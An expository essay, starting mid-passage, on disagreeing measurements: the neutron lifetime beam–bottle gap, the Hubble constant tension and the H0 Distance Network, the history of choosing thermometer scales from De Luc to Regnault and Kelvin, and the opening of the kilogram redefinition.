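The same experiment had a large hidden error earlier. Mishima recalls that two methods of measuring the amount of helium-3 differed by 5 percent, equivalent to about 50 seconds in the neutron lifetime. The group traced the difference to the accepted composition of a reference gas. After it recalibrated the gas, the two methods agreed to 0.4 percent.

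### What could settle it

Averaging J-PARC's value with the older beam results gives 886.0 ± 1.8 seconds, still 4 sigma from the bottle value. Silagadze's 2026 account still treats J-PARC's measurement as the recent one, and the evidence since the PSI meeting is mostly indirect. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) infers a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium left over from the early universe, since longer-lived neutrons would have left more helium. This is 2.4 sigma below the proton-counting value, but it depends heavily on the helium data. Mishima notes that if the lifetime alone had to explain a recent helium measurement with the Subaru telescope, it would be 845 seconds, which no laboratory experiment supports.

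Two new beam experiments should be more informative. BL3, the successor to the NIST experiment, will use a wider beam and trap protons more than 100 times faster. Wietfeldt expects it to reach a statistical uncertainty of 1 second in less than a day, which would let the team test one suspected error after another. It aims for a total uncertainty below 0.3 seconds, with data from 2027 to 2029. In Japan, the LiNA experiment will add a magnetic field to the electron-counting chamber, which should cut the background by a factor of 50. *soLenoid and tIme projectioN chAmber for neutron lifetime measurement* (2016) set its target at 0.1 percent, or about 0.9 seconds. The combinations of results would point to different causes:

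| BL3 (protons) | LiNA (electrons) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 878 | About 878 | The older proton-counting experiments contained an error |
| About 888 | About 878 | Proton counting contains an error that BL3 shares with its predecessors |
| About 888 | About 888 | Some neutrons decay without a proton or electron, or bottles lose neutrons in a way that nobody has noticed |
| About 878 | About 888 | Electron counting contains an error |

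More precise bottle experiments would help less, because the uncertainty of the bottle average is already about a thirtieth of the gap. UCNτ+, the next version of the Los Alamos experiment, will load 5 to 10 times as many neutrons. τSPECT, a magnetic trap at PSI that has begun taking data, is useful mainly because it is filled differently from UCNτ and could expose a loss that occurs only in UCNτ.

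The value of other proposed methods depends on which of the two lifetimes they measure. A spacecraft could count the neutrons that cosmic rays knock out of a planet's surface and see how many survive to different altitudes. This would give the total lifetime, as a bottle does, but without a container. Physicists have tried this with old data from the Lunar Prospector probe, but a competitive result would need a dedicated mission. Huber and Li (2026), in *How long can neutrons live?*, propose placing a small nuclear reactor beside XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, to measure how often antineutrinos turn protons into neutrons. That reaction is the reverse of beta decay, so its rate would give the lifetime for beta decay alone. Comparing that lifetime with the bottle value would show directly whether neutrons disappear in any other way.

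## Why do two routes to the Hubble constant give different values?

Astronomers measure the Hubble constant by two routes. One starts from galaxies near our own and gives about 73 km/s per megaparsec. The other starts from light almost 14 billion years old and gives about 67. Astronomers can compare the two results only by using a theory of how the universe has expanded since that light was emitted.

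Space is expanding, and the farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes:

v = H₀d

Here v is the galaxy's speed, d is its distance and H₀ is the Hubble constant. If H₀ is 73, a galaxy 100 megaparsecs away recedes at 7,300 km/s. Astronomers can measure the speed easily because the expansion stretches the galaxy's light to longer wavelengths, an effect called *redshift*. The distance is much harder to measure, and has been the source of most of the trouble in the history of the Hubble constant.

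### An older dispute

Edwin Hubble's 1929 value for the constant was about 500. At that rate, the universe would be about 2 billion years old, and radioactive dating had already shown that the Earth was older. Cervantes-Cota and colleagues trace the problem to a wrong calibration of the pulsating stars that astronomers used to judge distances. Astronomers corrected the calibration in the 1940s, and by 1955 the value had fallen to 180.

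From the 1970s, Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann argued for a Hubble constant near 50 and Gérard de Vaucouleurs for one near 100. Each side put its uncertainty at roughly 10 percent. They disagreed about how to correct for dust and for the way surveys of distant galaxies tend to pick up only the brightest ones. The dispute mostly subsided after the Hubble Space Telescope allowed astronomers to see individual pulsating stars in many more galaxies. In 2001 a team led by Wendy Freedman used these stars to obtain 72 ± 8.

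Both sides had been wrong by several times their stated uncertainties. Combining 50 ± 5 and 100 ± 10 gives a weighted mean of 60, with an uncertainty that the Birge ratio widens to 20. The resulting range of 40 to 80 includes the modern values but is too wide to be of much use.

### The late route: a ladder of distances

Astronomers can measure distances by pure geometry only out to about 10 megaparsecs, and usually not nearly that far. Galaxies that close are no use for finding H₀, because the gravity of their neighbours gives them extra speeds of a few hundred km/s. An extra 250 km/s is about a third of a galaxy's recession speed at 10 megaparsecs, but only 3 percent at 100. To measure distances of 100 megaparsecs, astronomers build a *distance ladder*, in which each method calibrates the next.

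The ladder starts with *anchors*, objects whose distance comes from geometry. The Gaia satellite measures how much nearby stars seem to shift as the Earth orbits the Sun. In the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, astronomers work out the true size of stars that eclipse each other in pairs and compare it with their apparent size. In the galaxy NGC 4258, clouds of water vapour orbit a black hole and emit microwaves, and their motion gives the true size of the orbits. The distance to NGC 4258 is uncertain by about 1.5 percent.

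The anchors contain *Cepheids*, the pulsating stars mentioned above, which are brighter the more slowly they pulsate. Once astronomers know the true brightness of a Cepheid with a given period, they can calculate the distance to Cepheids with the same period in other galaxies from how bright they look. Red giants are an alternative because they reach nearly the same maximum brightness everywhere, since the helium in their cores ignites at that point.

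Cepheids and red giants are not visible at 100 megaparsecs, but Type Ia supernovae are. These exploding stars all have nearly the same true brightness after a correction for how quickly they fade. They are rare, so astronomers look for nearby galaxies that have had one and also contain Cepheids or red giants. Suppose such a galaxy is 20 megaparsecs away, and its supernova looked 25 times brighter than one in a more distant galaxy. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so the second galaxy is 5 times as far away, at 100 megaparsecs. Its speed divided by its distance gives H₀.

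An error on a low rung affects every rung above it. If the anchors are 1 percent farther away than astronomers think, H₀ comes out 1 percent too high. To lower H₀ from 73.5 to 67.2, all the distances would have to be 9 percent larger, and the supernovae would have to be intrinsically about 20 percent brighter than the ladder implies.

### The early route: a ruler in the microwave background

For about its first 380,000 years, the universe was filled with hot plasma, and sound waves travelled through it. When the plasma cooled and formed atoms, the universe became transparent and the waves stopped. The light released then still reaches us as the *cosmic microwave background*. It is very slightly hotter in some directions than in others. The farthest distance a sound wave could have travelled, called the *sound horizon*, r_s, sets the typical size of the hot and cold patches.

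On the sky, the sound horizon covers an angle θ of about 0.6 degrees, or 0.0104 radians. The distance D to the plasma that released the light is then

D = r_s/θ

Cosmologists can't measure r_s directly, so they calculate it from the amounts of ordinary matter, dark matter and radiation in the early universe, which they infer from the pattern of patches of different sizes. The result is about 145 megaparsecs on today's scale, which puts D at about 13,900 megaparsecs.

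The last step connects D with today's expansion. The distance that light has covered depends on how fast the universe expanded at every moment along the way:

D = c ∫ dz/H(z), with H(z) = H₀√(Ω_m(1 + z)³ + 1 − Ω_m)

The integral runs from a redshift z of 0, which is today, to about 1,090. Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's present energy, and c is the speed of light. The formula leaves out radiation, which is significant only at very high redshifts. H(z) comes from the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe contains ordinary matter, cold dark matter and a constant dark energy. Cosmologists choose the H₀ that makes the integral equal to D.

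This method is precise but sensitive to errors in the theory. If the density of matter stays fixed, raising H₀ from 67.2 to 73.5 shortens D by less than 2 percent. Cosmologists know θ to about 0.03 percent, so they can easily tell these two distances apart. But if the calculated sound horizon were wrong by 2 percent, H₀ would be wrong by about 9 percent.

Combined data from the Planck satellite and from telescopes at the South Pole and in the Atacama Desert give a Hubble constant of 67.24 ± 0.35. This figure is the standard model's prediction of today's expansion rate, not a direct measurement, so if the model is wrong, the actual rate could differ slightly. The late route also needs theory to get from its observations to the expansion rate, but it assumes less, mainly that stars and supernovae behave the same way in nearby and distant galaxies.

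### A network instead of a ladder

For years the best-known late value came from the SH0ES team, which uses Cepheids and supernovae. Its 2022 result was 73.04 ± 1.04. Critics could suspect an error in that one distance ladder. In March 2025, about 40 specialists met at the International Space Science Institute (ISSI) in Bern to combine the main local methods. They named their group the H0 Distance Network and published *The Local Distance Network* in April 2026.

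The group chose its methods before it calculated anything. After discussing the strengths and weaknesses of each method, the participants held a binding secret vote, and a method entered the main analysis, or *baseline*, if it received more than half of the votes. All 32 voters accepted Type Ia supernovae, and 28 of 29 accepted Cepheids. A method based on Type II supernovae, which are collapsing massive stars, got 15 of 32 votes, two short of a majority.

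The vote made it hard to choose methods to get a particular combined result, but it was not a blind analysis like NIST's measurement of Newton's constant, because the participants were experts who knew roughly what value each method had given. The mixture of people may have been a more useful safeguard. According to ICCUB, the University of Barcelona's cosmology institute, its members came from the early-universe side and acted as "neutral arbiters" when necessary.

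The group then combined the distances themselves instead of averaging published values of H₀. This matters because many distances share an input. For example, every distance from red giants in the baseline depends on the distance to NGC 4258. Averaging doesn't shrink a shared uncertainty, which is also why the uncertainty on the average of the older proton radius measurements was probably too small. The network records all such shared uncertainties in a *covariance matrix* and weights the data accordingly.

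The baseline result is 73.50 ± 0.81 km/s/Mpc, which differs from the microwave background value by 7.1 sigma. Chi-squared per degree of freedom is 0.99, so the distances in the network agree with each other about as well as their uncertainties predict.

### Dropping one method at a time

To check whether one bad method caused the high value, the group removed methods and instruments one by one and recalculated. The last column of the table gives the tension between each result and 67.24 ± 0.35.

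| Change to the baseline | H₀ (km/s per megaparsec) | Tension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.50 ± 0.81 | 7.1 sigma |
| Without Cepheids | 72.51 ± 1.30 | 3.9 sigma |
| Without Type Ia supernovae | Within 0.1 of the baseline, ± 1.79 | 3.4 sigma |
| Without the Hubble Space Telescope | 73.75 ± 1.33 | 4.7 sigma |
| Without the James Webb Space Telescope | 73.00 ± 0.86 | 6.2 sigma |
| Without corrections for galaxies' own motions | 73.06 ± 0.80 | 6.7 sigma |
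| With every available method added | 73.99 ± 0.70 | 8.6 sigma |

The tension falls in several rows mainly because the uncertainty grows. Removing Cepheids changed the Hubble constant the most, but mostly because this also removed the 20 of 55 nearby supernovae whose distances come only from Cepheids. When the group compared results for the same 35 supernovae with and without Cepheids, the difference was only 0.35.

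The last row is less reliable than it looks because it includes the Tully–Fisher method, which estimates a spiral galaxy's brightness from how fast it rotates. These data scatter much more than expected from their stated uncertainties, and the group advises against using the result.

Drop-one tests have two limits. The results share most of their data, so they would be close to each other even if the shared data were wrong, and their agreement should not count as many separate confirmations. Removing one method also can't expose an error that affects several methods at once. For this reason the group also built two routes that have no data in common:

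- The first uses anchors in the Milky Way and the two Magellanic Clouds, Cepheids and Type Ia supernovae, with some additional data on elliptical galaxies. It gives 73.11 ± 0.92.
- The second uses NGC 4258, red giants, the graininess of distant galaxies' images (which look smoother the farther away they are) and water clouds around distant black holes. It gives 73.43 ± 1.80.

The second route uses neither Cepheids nor Type Ia supernovae, which are usually suspected of causing the discrepancy, and it still gives a value 3.4 sigma above the early-universe one. This is stronger evidence against a single ladder error than any of the drop-one results. Philosophers disagree about how much agreement between different methods proves, but here it at least rules out any explanation that depends on Cepheids alone.

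ISSI's *A Global Astronomical Collaboration Achieves a 1% Precision Measurement* reports that the group's work "effectively rules out" a single overlooked error in the local distances. It leaves open whether new physics or a reassessment of the early-universe calculation would resolve the discrepancy. In a June conference talk, *From Distance Ladder to Network*, Ozulker (2026) gave the same baseline value and described it as stable across more than 30 variants.

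### The Chicago-Carnegie values

Some distance ladders give lower values. The Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program, also led by Freedman, prefers red giants to Cepheids, partly because Cepheids in distant galaxies are hard to separate from neighbouring stars. In 2021 it obtained 69.8 ± 1.7. This is 2.0 sigma below the network's value and 1.5 sigma above the early one, so it is compatible with either.

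*Dissecting the Hubble tension* (Pantos and Perivolaropoulos, 2026) also lists later results from the program's work with the Webb telescope. Cepheids gave 72.05 ± 3.60, and a class of carbon-rich stars gave 67.8 ± 2.7. Another team got 74.7 ± 3.1 from the same kind of carbon-rich stars. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos attribute the difference to how the two teams selected their stars and set the zero point of the brightness scale.

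Defenders of the higher value reply that the low results come mostly from small samples of supernovae. Individual supernovae differ a little in brightness, so a small sample can be off by a few percent even if every distance in it is right. The network's test without Cepheids supports this, because removing 20 supernovae lowered the result more than removing the Cepheid data did. The network also includes the Chicago-Carnegie distances, which agree with other groups' red-giant distances within the expected uncertainties. If the distances agree, the dispute must be mainly about which supernovae to use and how to analyse them.

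The reply about crowded stars is also fairly convincing. The Webb telescope separates stars much better than Hubble does, and leaving out all Hubble data raises the network's value slightly above the baseline instead of lowering it.

Treating similar data differently can still lower the Cepheid result by almost 3 km/s per megaparsec, nearly half of the gap between the two routes. A 2025 analysis by Wojtak, listed by Pantos and Perivolaropoulos, gives 70.59 ± 1.15, while the SH0ES team's latest value is 73.49 ± 0.93. Both use the same three anchors and the same types of star and supernova.

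### Measurements that avoid the sound horizon

If the problem were simply a difference between the early and late universe, other late methods ought to agree with the ladder. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos collected 88 measurements that don't use the sound horizon and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Number | Average H₀ | Assumes the standard expansion history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ladder | 30 | 72.73 ± 0.39 | No |
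| Other late methods, standard model | 33 | 67.61 ± 0.96 | Yes |
| Other late methods, no cosmological model | 16 | 71.03 ± 0.69 | No |
| Early-universe data without the sound horizon | 9 | 69.07 ± 0.44 | Yes |

The 58 measurements that don't use the distance ladder average 69.37 ± 0.34, which is 6.5 sigma below the distance-ladder measurements. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos conclude that the real division is between the distance ladder and everything else. When they allow for shared data, the tension falls to 3.9 sigma.

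The nine early-universe measurements carry about 60 percent of the weight in the average of 58, so this comparison is still largely between late and early data. The other 49 average 69.9 ± 0.6. The ladder's uncertainty of 0.39 is also too small, since the network, which tracked the shared inputs one by one, has a baseline uncertainty of 0.81. The average of the other 49 differs from the network's value by 3.7 sigma.

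Some of the 49 values also depend on choices made in the analysis. One comes from a quasar whose light reaches us by several paths around a cluster of galaxies. In 2023 Liu and colleagues tried 16 models of the cluster, which gave values from 55 to 90. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos adopted 59.1 ± 3.6, from the two models that best matched the observed shapes of the galaxies, but averaging all 16 gives 67.5 with a much larger uncertainty. If we use that value and a similar alternative for one other measurement, both of which they tested themselves, their claim still holds, but as a moderate disagreement of 3.1 sigma. Allowing for shared data would reduce the tension further.

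They also suggest that assuming the standard model lowers H₀ by about 3.4, the difference between the two groups of other late methods. This evidence is much weaker, because a single entry, 71.59 ± 0.94, has more than half the weight in the group of 16. Without it, that group's average is 70.4 ± 1.0, and the difference from the other group shrinks from 2.9 to 2.0 sigma. In a direct comparison, two teams analysed the same exploding star, Supernova Refsdal, whose light a galaxy cluster had split into several images. The team that assumed the standard model got 66.6, while the team that avoided it got 66.3.

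Another assumption, about how mass is distributed in galaxies, made a much bigger difference to measurements of this type. When a galaxy bends a quasar's light along several paths, flickers in the quasar arrive at different times, and astronomers can calculate H₀ from the delays if they know how the galaxy's mass is distributed. In 2020 one collaboration assumed a simple mass profile and obtained 74.2 ± 1.6. Later that year, it dropped this assumption and used the motions of stars in the galaxies instead. The value fell to 67.4, and the uncertainty more than doubled, to about 4. The first result had looked like precise support for the distance ladder, but its precision came largely from the assumed mass profile. The collaboration's 2025 value of 71.6, with an uncertainty of about 3.6, is too uncertain to favor either route's value.

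### Which explanation fits best?

To explain the gap between 73.5 and 67.2, the distance ladder would need a large error, equal to 0.19 magnitudes (astronomers' measure of brightness). The network's Cepheid distances from its three anchors differ from the overall solution by 0.02 magnitudes or less, so a bad anchor could explain only a small part of the gap. Several smaller errors would have to add up in the same direction. This is possible, particularly if supernovae in galaxies with visible Cepheids differ slightly from more distant supernovae, but the second independent route would then need an unrelated error of about the same size.

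A fault in the microwave background data is also unlikely. Cosmologists can leave those data out, calculate the sound horizon from the amounts of light elements made after the big bang, and look for the same length in the way galaxies cluster in a large survey called DESI. This gives a Hubble constant of 68.51 ± 0.58, which is 5.0 sigma below the network's value. The calculation still depends on standard physics before the plasma cleared, so it can't rule out an error in the theory.

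The best-known attempt to change that theory is *early dark energy*. It adds a form of energy that briefly sped up the expansion before the plasma cleared and then faded away. Sound waves would have had less time to travel, so the sound horizon would be smaller, and the same observed angle would imply a shorter distance and a higher H₀. For the microwave background alone, a reduction of about 2 percent would be enough. But galaxy surveys fix the product of H₀ and the sound horizon fairly tightly, so raising H₀ to 73.5 requires a sound horizon about 8 percent smaller.

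Early dark energy models have considerable drawbacks. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos report that they usually close only part of the gap and need fine-tuning, since the extra energy has to appear and vanish at about the right time. The models also tend to make matter clump more strongly than galaxy surveys suggest. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos add that, if early dark energy were the explanation, methods that don't use the sound horizon should give values near 73, but most give lower ones. This objection is weaker than it seems for their nine early-universe measurements, because some of them rely on another length from the young universe, set when matter began to outweigh radiation, and early dark energy would probably change that length too.

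Changes to the recent expansion do not help much either. There are hints in DESI's data, at about 2 to 3 sigma, that dark energy is weakening, but weakening dark energy lowers the H₀ inferred from the microwave background, which widens the disagreement. Some theorists propose that we live in an unusually empty region, or that gravity changed in strength by about 4 percent roughly 140 million years ago, which would make nearby supernovae differ from distant ones. These ideas would explain why the ladder gives a different value from other late methods, but nobody has a well-motivated theory of why such a change happened.

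The evidence counts most strongly against a single mistake on the ladder, but it gives much weaker support for any particular alternative. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos suggest a 2 percent error in the ladder combined with a modest departure from the standard model, and current data don't exclude this.

A method that needs neither the ladder nor the sound horizon would be the most useful addition. When two neutron stars merge, the shape of the gravitational waves shows their strength at the source, and comparing that with their strength on arrival gives the distance. If astronomers also see a flash of light, they can identify the galaxy and measure its redshift. The merger they observed in 2017 gives 75.5 ± 5.4, which is compatible with both values. If the errors of different mergers are independent, about 20 events measured equally well would reduce the uncertainty to 1.2, enough to separate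 67 from 73 at 5 sigma.

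## How did scientists choose between thermometers that disagreed?

Early thermometer makers had no agreed definition of temperature, whereas astronomers who disagree about the Hubble constant agree on what it is. The makers knew that some things were hotter than others, but the readings on their thermometers depended on the liquid inside.

A maker marked a thermometer at two *fixed points*, melting ice and boiling water, and divided the space between them into equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the 2004 book of that name by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings for three liquids in degrees Celsius:

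| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns agree at the top and bottom only because the makers set them to. Water is the oddest of the three, partly because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C.

The fixed points were also a problem, but a more manageable one. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo) recounts that the best thermometers of the 1770s put the boiling point of water at temperatures several degrees Fahrenheit apart. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Steam at standard atmospheric pressure turned out to be a much steadier reference. An experimenter can check that steam is steady with any thermometer that returns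 to the same mark each time, even if the temperature at that mark is wrong. Choosing between mercury and alcohol thermometers halfway between the fixed points is harder, because it requires knowing the true temperature there.

### A test that needs its own answer

The obvious test, which is to see which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, requires a thermometer that scientists already trust, because they have to plot each liquid's volume against its temperature.

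The table shows what happens if they use one of the rival liquids as the standard. As the alcohol thermometer rises from 0 to 22, mercury rises 25 divisions, or 1.14 per degree of alcohol. As alcohol rises from 70 to 100, mercury again rises 25 divisions, which is only 0.83 per degree. The same readings therefore fit two descriptions: mercury expands more and more slowly as it warms if alcohol is the standard, and alcohol expands faster and faster if mercury is.

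Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" is from the Greek for law). Scientists want to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a thermometer's column. They need a law X = f(Y) to infer X from Y, but they can't test that law without knowing X separately. Anyone could check the expansion coefficient in the steel rod's linking theory with a ruler and a thermometer, but here the linking theory was about the thermometer itself.

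### Define, choose or discover?

One response is to deny that the thermometers disagree. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, a view called *operationalism*. On this view, "mercury temperature" and "alcohol temperature" are two quantities, like the distances by road and in a straight line between two towns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists the objections that operationalism multiplies concepts until simple general theories become impossible, and that it makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable, since each procedure defines the quantity it measures.

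*Conventionalists* keep one concept of temperature but say that people have to choose the standard. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which liquid expands more uniformly until someone picks a standard liquid. A conventionalist can still have a reason for the choice, such as making the laws of heat as simple as possible. *Realists* hold that temperature has a true value, and that at most one of the three thermometers is right at the halfway point. Realism best explains why people tried to improve thermometers, but only realists have to break the circle.

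De Luc and most of the others who worked on the problem before the 1840s wanted the true scale.

### Mixing hot and cold water

In 1772, De Luc published a method of testing thermometers against a temperature he could calculate. Equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C, mixed without losing any heat, ought to reach 50 °C, so he took the thermometer that read 50 in the mixture to be the true one.

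De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between the fixed points. Converted to Celsius, his mercury thermometer read 48.3 when a mixture of equal parts freezing and boiling water should have been at 50. Olive oil read 47.3, alcohol 42.1 and water 24.0. Mercury was the closest, and De Luc declared that nature had given us the metal "for making thermometers". He also mixed water in other proportions to get calculated temperatures every few degrees, and found that even mercury expanded a little less per degree at the cold end than at the hot end.

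The calculation assumes that water's *specific heat* is constant, meaning that warming it by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether it is cold or hot. Most scientists then thought of heat as a substance, caloric, but they disagreed about how bodies held it. The English chemist John Dalton followed a theory in which a body is like a bucket, with caloric as the water and temperature as the water level. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix, so he reasoned that the bucket gets narrower and the level rises, making the mixture hotter than De Luc had calculated. The French physicist René-Just Haüy followed a rival theory, in which some caloric combines chemically with matter and doesn't affect its temperature. He thought that more of it combined at low temperatures, so cold water took more heat per degree and the mixture should be cooler than De Luc had calculated.

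Modern measurements show that the specific heat of liquid water varies by only about 1 percent between 0 and 100 °C, so De Luc's assumption that it is constant was nearly right. He couldn't have shown this, though, because measuring the heat needed for each degree requires a thermometer that marks equal degrees. His method avoided a circular assumption about the liquid in the thermometer only by making one about the water in the bucket.

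Other theorists preferred gases. Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1802 that all the gases they tried expanded by the same fraction between the same two temperatures, which suggested that the particular properties of each gas interfered little with the effect of heat. But as Chang notes, gases could all expand alike and still expand unevenly as the temperature rose. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to show that they expand evenly. Using assumptions about caloric, he derived that a gas of density ρ, in which each molecule holds an amount c of free caloric, has pressure P = K₁ρ²c² and temperature T = K₂ρc². Dividing one by the other gives P = KρT, where K is K₁/K₂, so the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. Physicists now accept this result for ideal gases but not the theory behind it, since caloric doesn't exist. At the time, the derivation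 could persuade only people who already believed its assumptions.

### Regnault asks for less

In the 1840s the French government commissioned Henri Victor Regnault to measure the physical data that engineers needed for steam engines. He had to choose a thermometer, and he wanted a test that did not depend on any theory of heat. He required that instruments of one type give the same reading in the same situation, a test called *comparability*. AI evaluators could require the same of their tests.

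Regnault filled thermometers with mercury but made them from different kinds of glass, then compared them with an air thermometer. NYU gives his 1847 results, two of which appear here in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
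| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The height of the mercury column depends on how much more the mercury expands than the glass around it, and different glasses expand differently. Air expands about 20 times as much as mercury, so the container makes a much smaller difference in an air thermometer.

Regnault tested the air thermometers by varying the density of the air inside them. At 0 °C, one held air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and the other held air about a quarter less dense, at 583. Up to about 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. At that temperature, the mercury thermometers differed by about 6 degrees, 20 times as much. Regnault called the air thermometer "a perfectly comparable instrument" and used nothing else above 100 °C.

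The test's only general assumption is that a real physical property has a single value in a given situation, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*. Regnault didn't need to know how much heat water absorbs, what heat is or whether air expands evenly. If two thermometers in the same bath read 360.5 and 354, at least one of them is wrong whatever the true temperature is.

The air thermometer had thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb, and Regnault measured the temperature of the air in them with a mercury thermometer, even though he had just discredited that instrument. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the tubes held little air and were at moderate temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers hardly differ. He adds that Regnault was judging the final readings, regardless of how he had obtained them. This second reason is weaker, because the comparison would not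 have revealed an error that the mercury thermometer caused equally in both air thermometers.

### What passing the test does not prove

Comparability is a better test for rejecting thermometers than for accepting them, because thermometers can agree and still be wrong. A set of thermometers all stuck at 20 °C would pass. Air thermometers could also all agree if air always expanded unevenly in the same way. BIPM's two measurements of Newton's constant could likewise have shared an error, because they used the same design.

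Chang points out that the comparability test might also have been inconclusive, because several types of thermometer could have passed and still disagreed with each other, or all of them could have failed. Regnault came close to the first situation when he tried another gas. A thermometer filled with what NYU labels "sulfuric acid", probably the gas now called sulphur dioxide, read 317.73 °C when the air thermometer read 320.68 °C. Comparability among air thermometers can't show which of the two gases gives a reading closer to the true temperature.

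The verdict also depends on what counts as one type of thermometer. A defender of mercury could have specified the glass, and the mercury thermometers would then have agreed with each other much better. The test is demanding only if the experimenter varies things that ought not to matter. Regnault varied the density of the air and tested up to about 340 °C, but he could always have varied something else. Granados Mateo describes the decision to stop as a matter of trained judgement. I think this is right, and that Regnault judged well because the gap between the two types was so large.

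Regnault's result also undermines the simpler positions. For example, defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads requires specifying which one, because mercury thermometers can disagree with each other.

### A scale without a substance

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised Regnault's work but wrote that the air thermometer gave only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it depended on the properties of one substance. He also ruled out De Luc's approach of counting equal additions of heat as equal steps in temperature, since experiments had by then shown that specific heats vary.

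Thomson took his principle from Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines. An engine produces work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, much as a water wheel does from falling water. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which a unit of heat yields a fixed amount of work. This made the scale *absolute*, by which he meant independent of any particular substance.

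On Thomson's first scale, the degrees of an air thermometer are unequal, because a degree yields less work at high temperature than at low. The scale has no lowest number. Air would shrink to nothing at −273 °C if it kept contracting at the same rate, and that point is infinitely far down on Thomson's scale.

The 1848 paper still assumed that heat passes through an engine without any of it turning into work, which James Joule's experiments soon showed to be false. In 1854 Thomson and Joule adopted a new definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at the higher temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at the lower temperature T₂, then

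T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

For example, a perfect engine working between boiling water and melting ice would release 732 joules of heat to the ice for every 1,000 it took from the water. If the two temperatures are 100 degrees apart and T₂ is the temperature of the ice, then T₂/(T₂ + 100) = 0.732, so ice melts at about 273 degrees above absolute zero. This result doesn't depend on the properties of mercury, alcohol or air.

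### Standards that correct themselves

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson's definition needed a practical instrument. According to thermodynamics, a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the absolute temperature exactly. Real gases are not quite ideal, so Joule and Thomson set out to measure the difference. They forced gas through a porous plug from high pressure to low pressure. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but air at room temperature cools by about a quarter of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure it loses. They could use the size of this change to calculate how far a thermometer filled with a real gas departs from the absolute scale.

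Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling with an ordinary thermometer, but this apparent circularity did little harm because the cooling was small. If the thermometer's degrees were 1 percent too large or too small, a measured cooling of 0.25 degrees would be wrong by only 0.0025 degrees. A roughly correct thermometer could therefore measure the small correction well enough to make the next thermometer better. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a later nineteenth-century paper, credits Joule and Thomson with establishing the "practical agreement" of Regnault's air thermometers with the absolute scale.

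Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from a standard that they can't fully justify, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the circularity as harmless on this account, because scientists work out what temperature is and how to measure it together, using each answer to refine the other. The circularity was a problem only for people who insisted on a starting point that assumed nothing.

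According to *The Problem of Coordination* (2025), a preprint, Regnault's measurements showed that gases behave differently from one another but come closer to a single law at low pressure. In 1889 metrologists adopted an international temperature scale based on a hydrogen thermometer, and they have revised the scale several times since. Someone who uses an old, very precise temperature may therefore need to know which version of the scale it refers to.

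Iteration works less well when the starting instrument is badly wrong. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring the heat of furnaces by how far small pieces of clay shrank. He linked his scale to Fahrenheit's with a piece of silver, and according to NYU this put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977 °F, or about 10,000 °C. Other methods gave anything from about 870 to 1,900 °C, and the modern value is about 1,150 to 1,200 °C. Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main advantage was agreeing better with each other. Wedgwood's critics were closer to the truth, but they could not fix his scale with a small correction, as Joule and Thomson did, so they replaced it.

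## Why did the kilogram wait for two methods to agree?

Thomson's scale made temperature independent of any particular substance, but the unit of mass depended on a single object until 20 May 2019. From 1889 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder that BIPM kept in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. Metrologists wanted to define the kilogram instead through the Planck constant, h, which links a photon's energy to its frequency. Years before making the change, they specified in writing how closely two very different experiments would first have to agree.

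### Why the metal cylinder had to go

The prototype always had a mass of exactly 1 kg, because the kilogram was defined as its mass. If someone had scratched it, everything else would have measured slightly more in kilograms. Over a century, its official copies gained about 50 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) relative to it, roughly the weight of an eyelash. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it.

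BIPM's staff told a 2017 meeting that their metal working standards were losing mass, and that the wear seemed to happen when a machine loaded them onto a balance. The ampere, the mole and the candela depended on the kilogram, so any drift in it affected them too.

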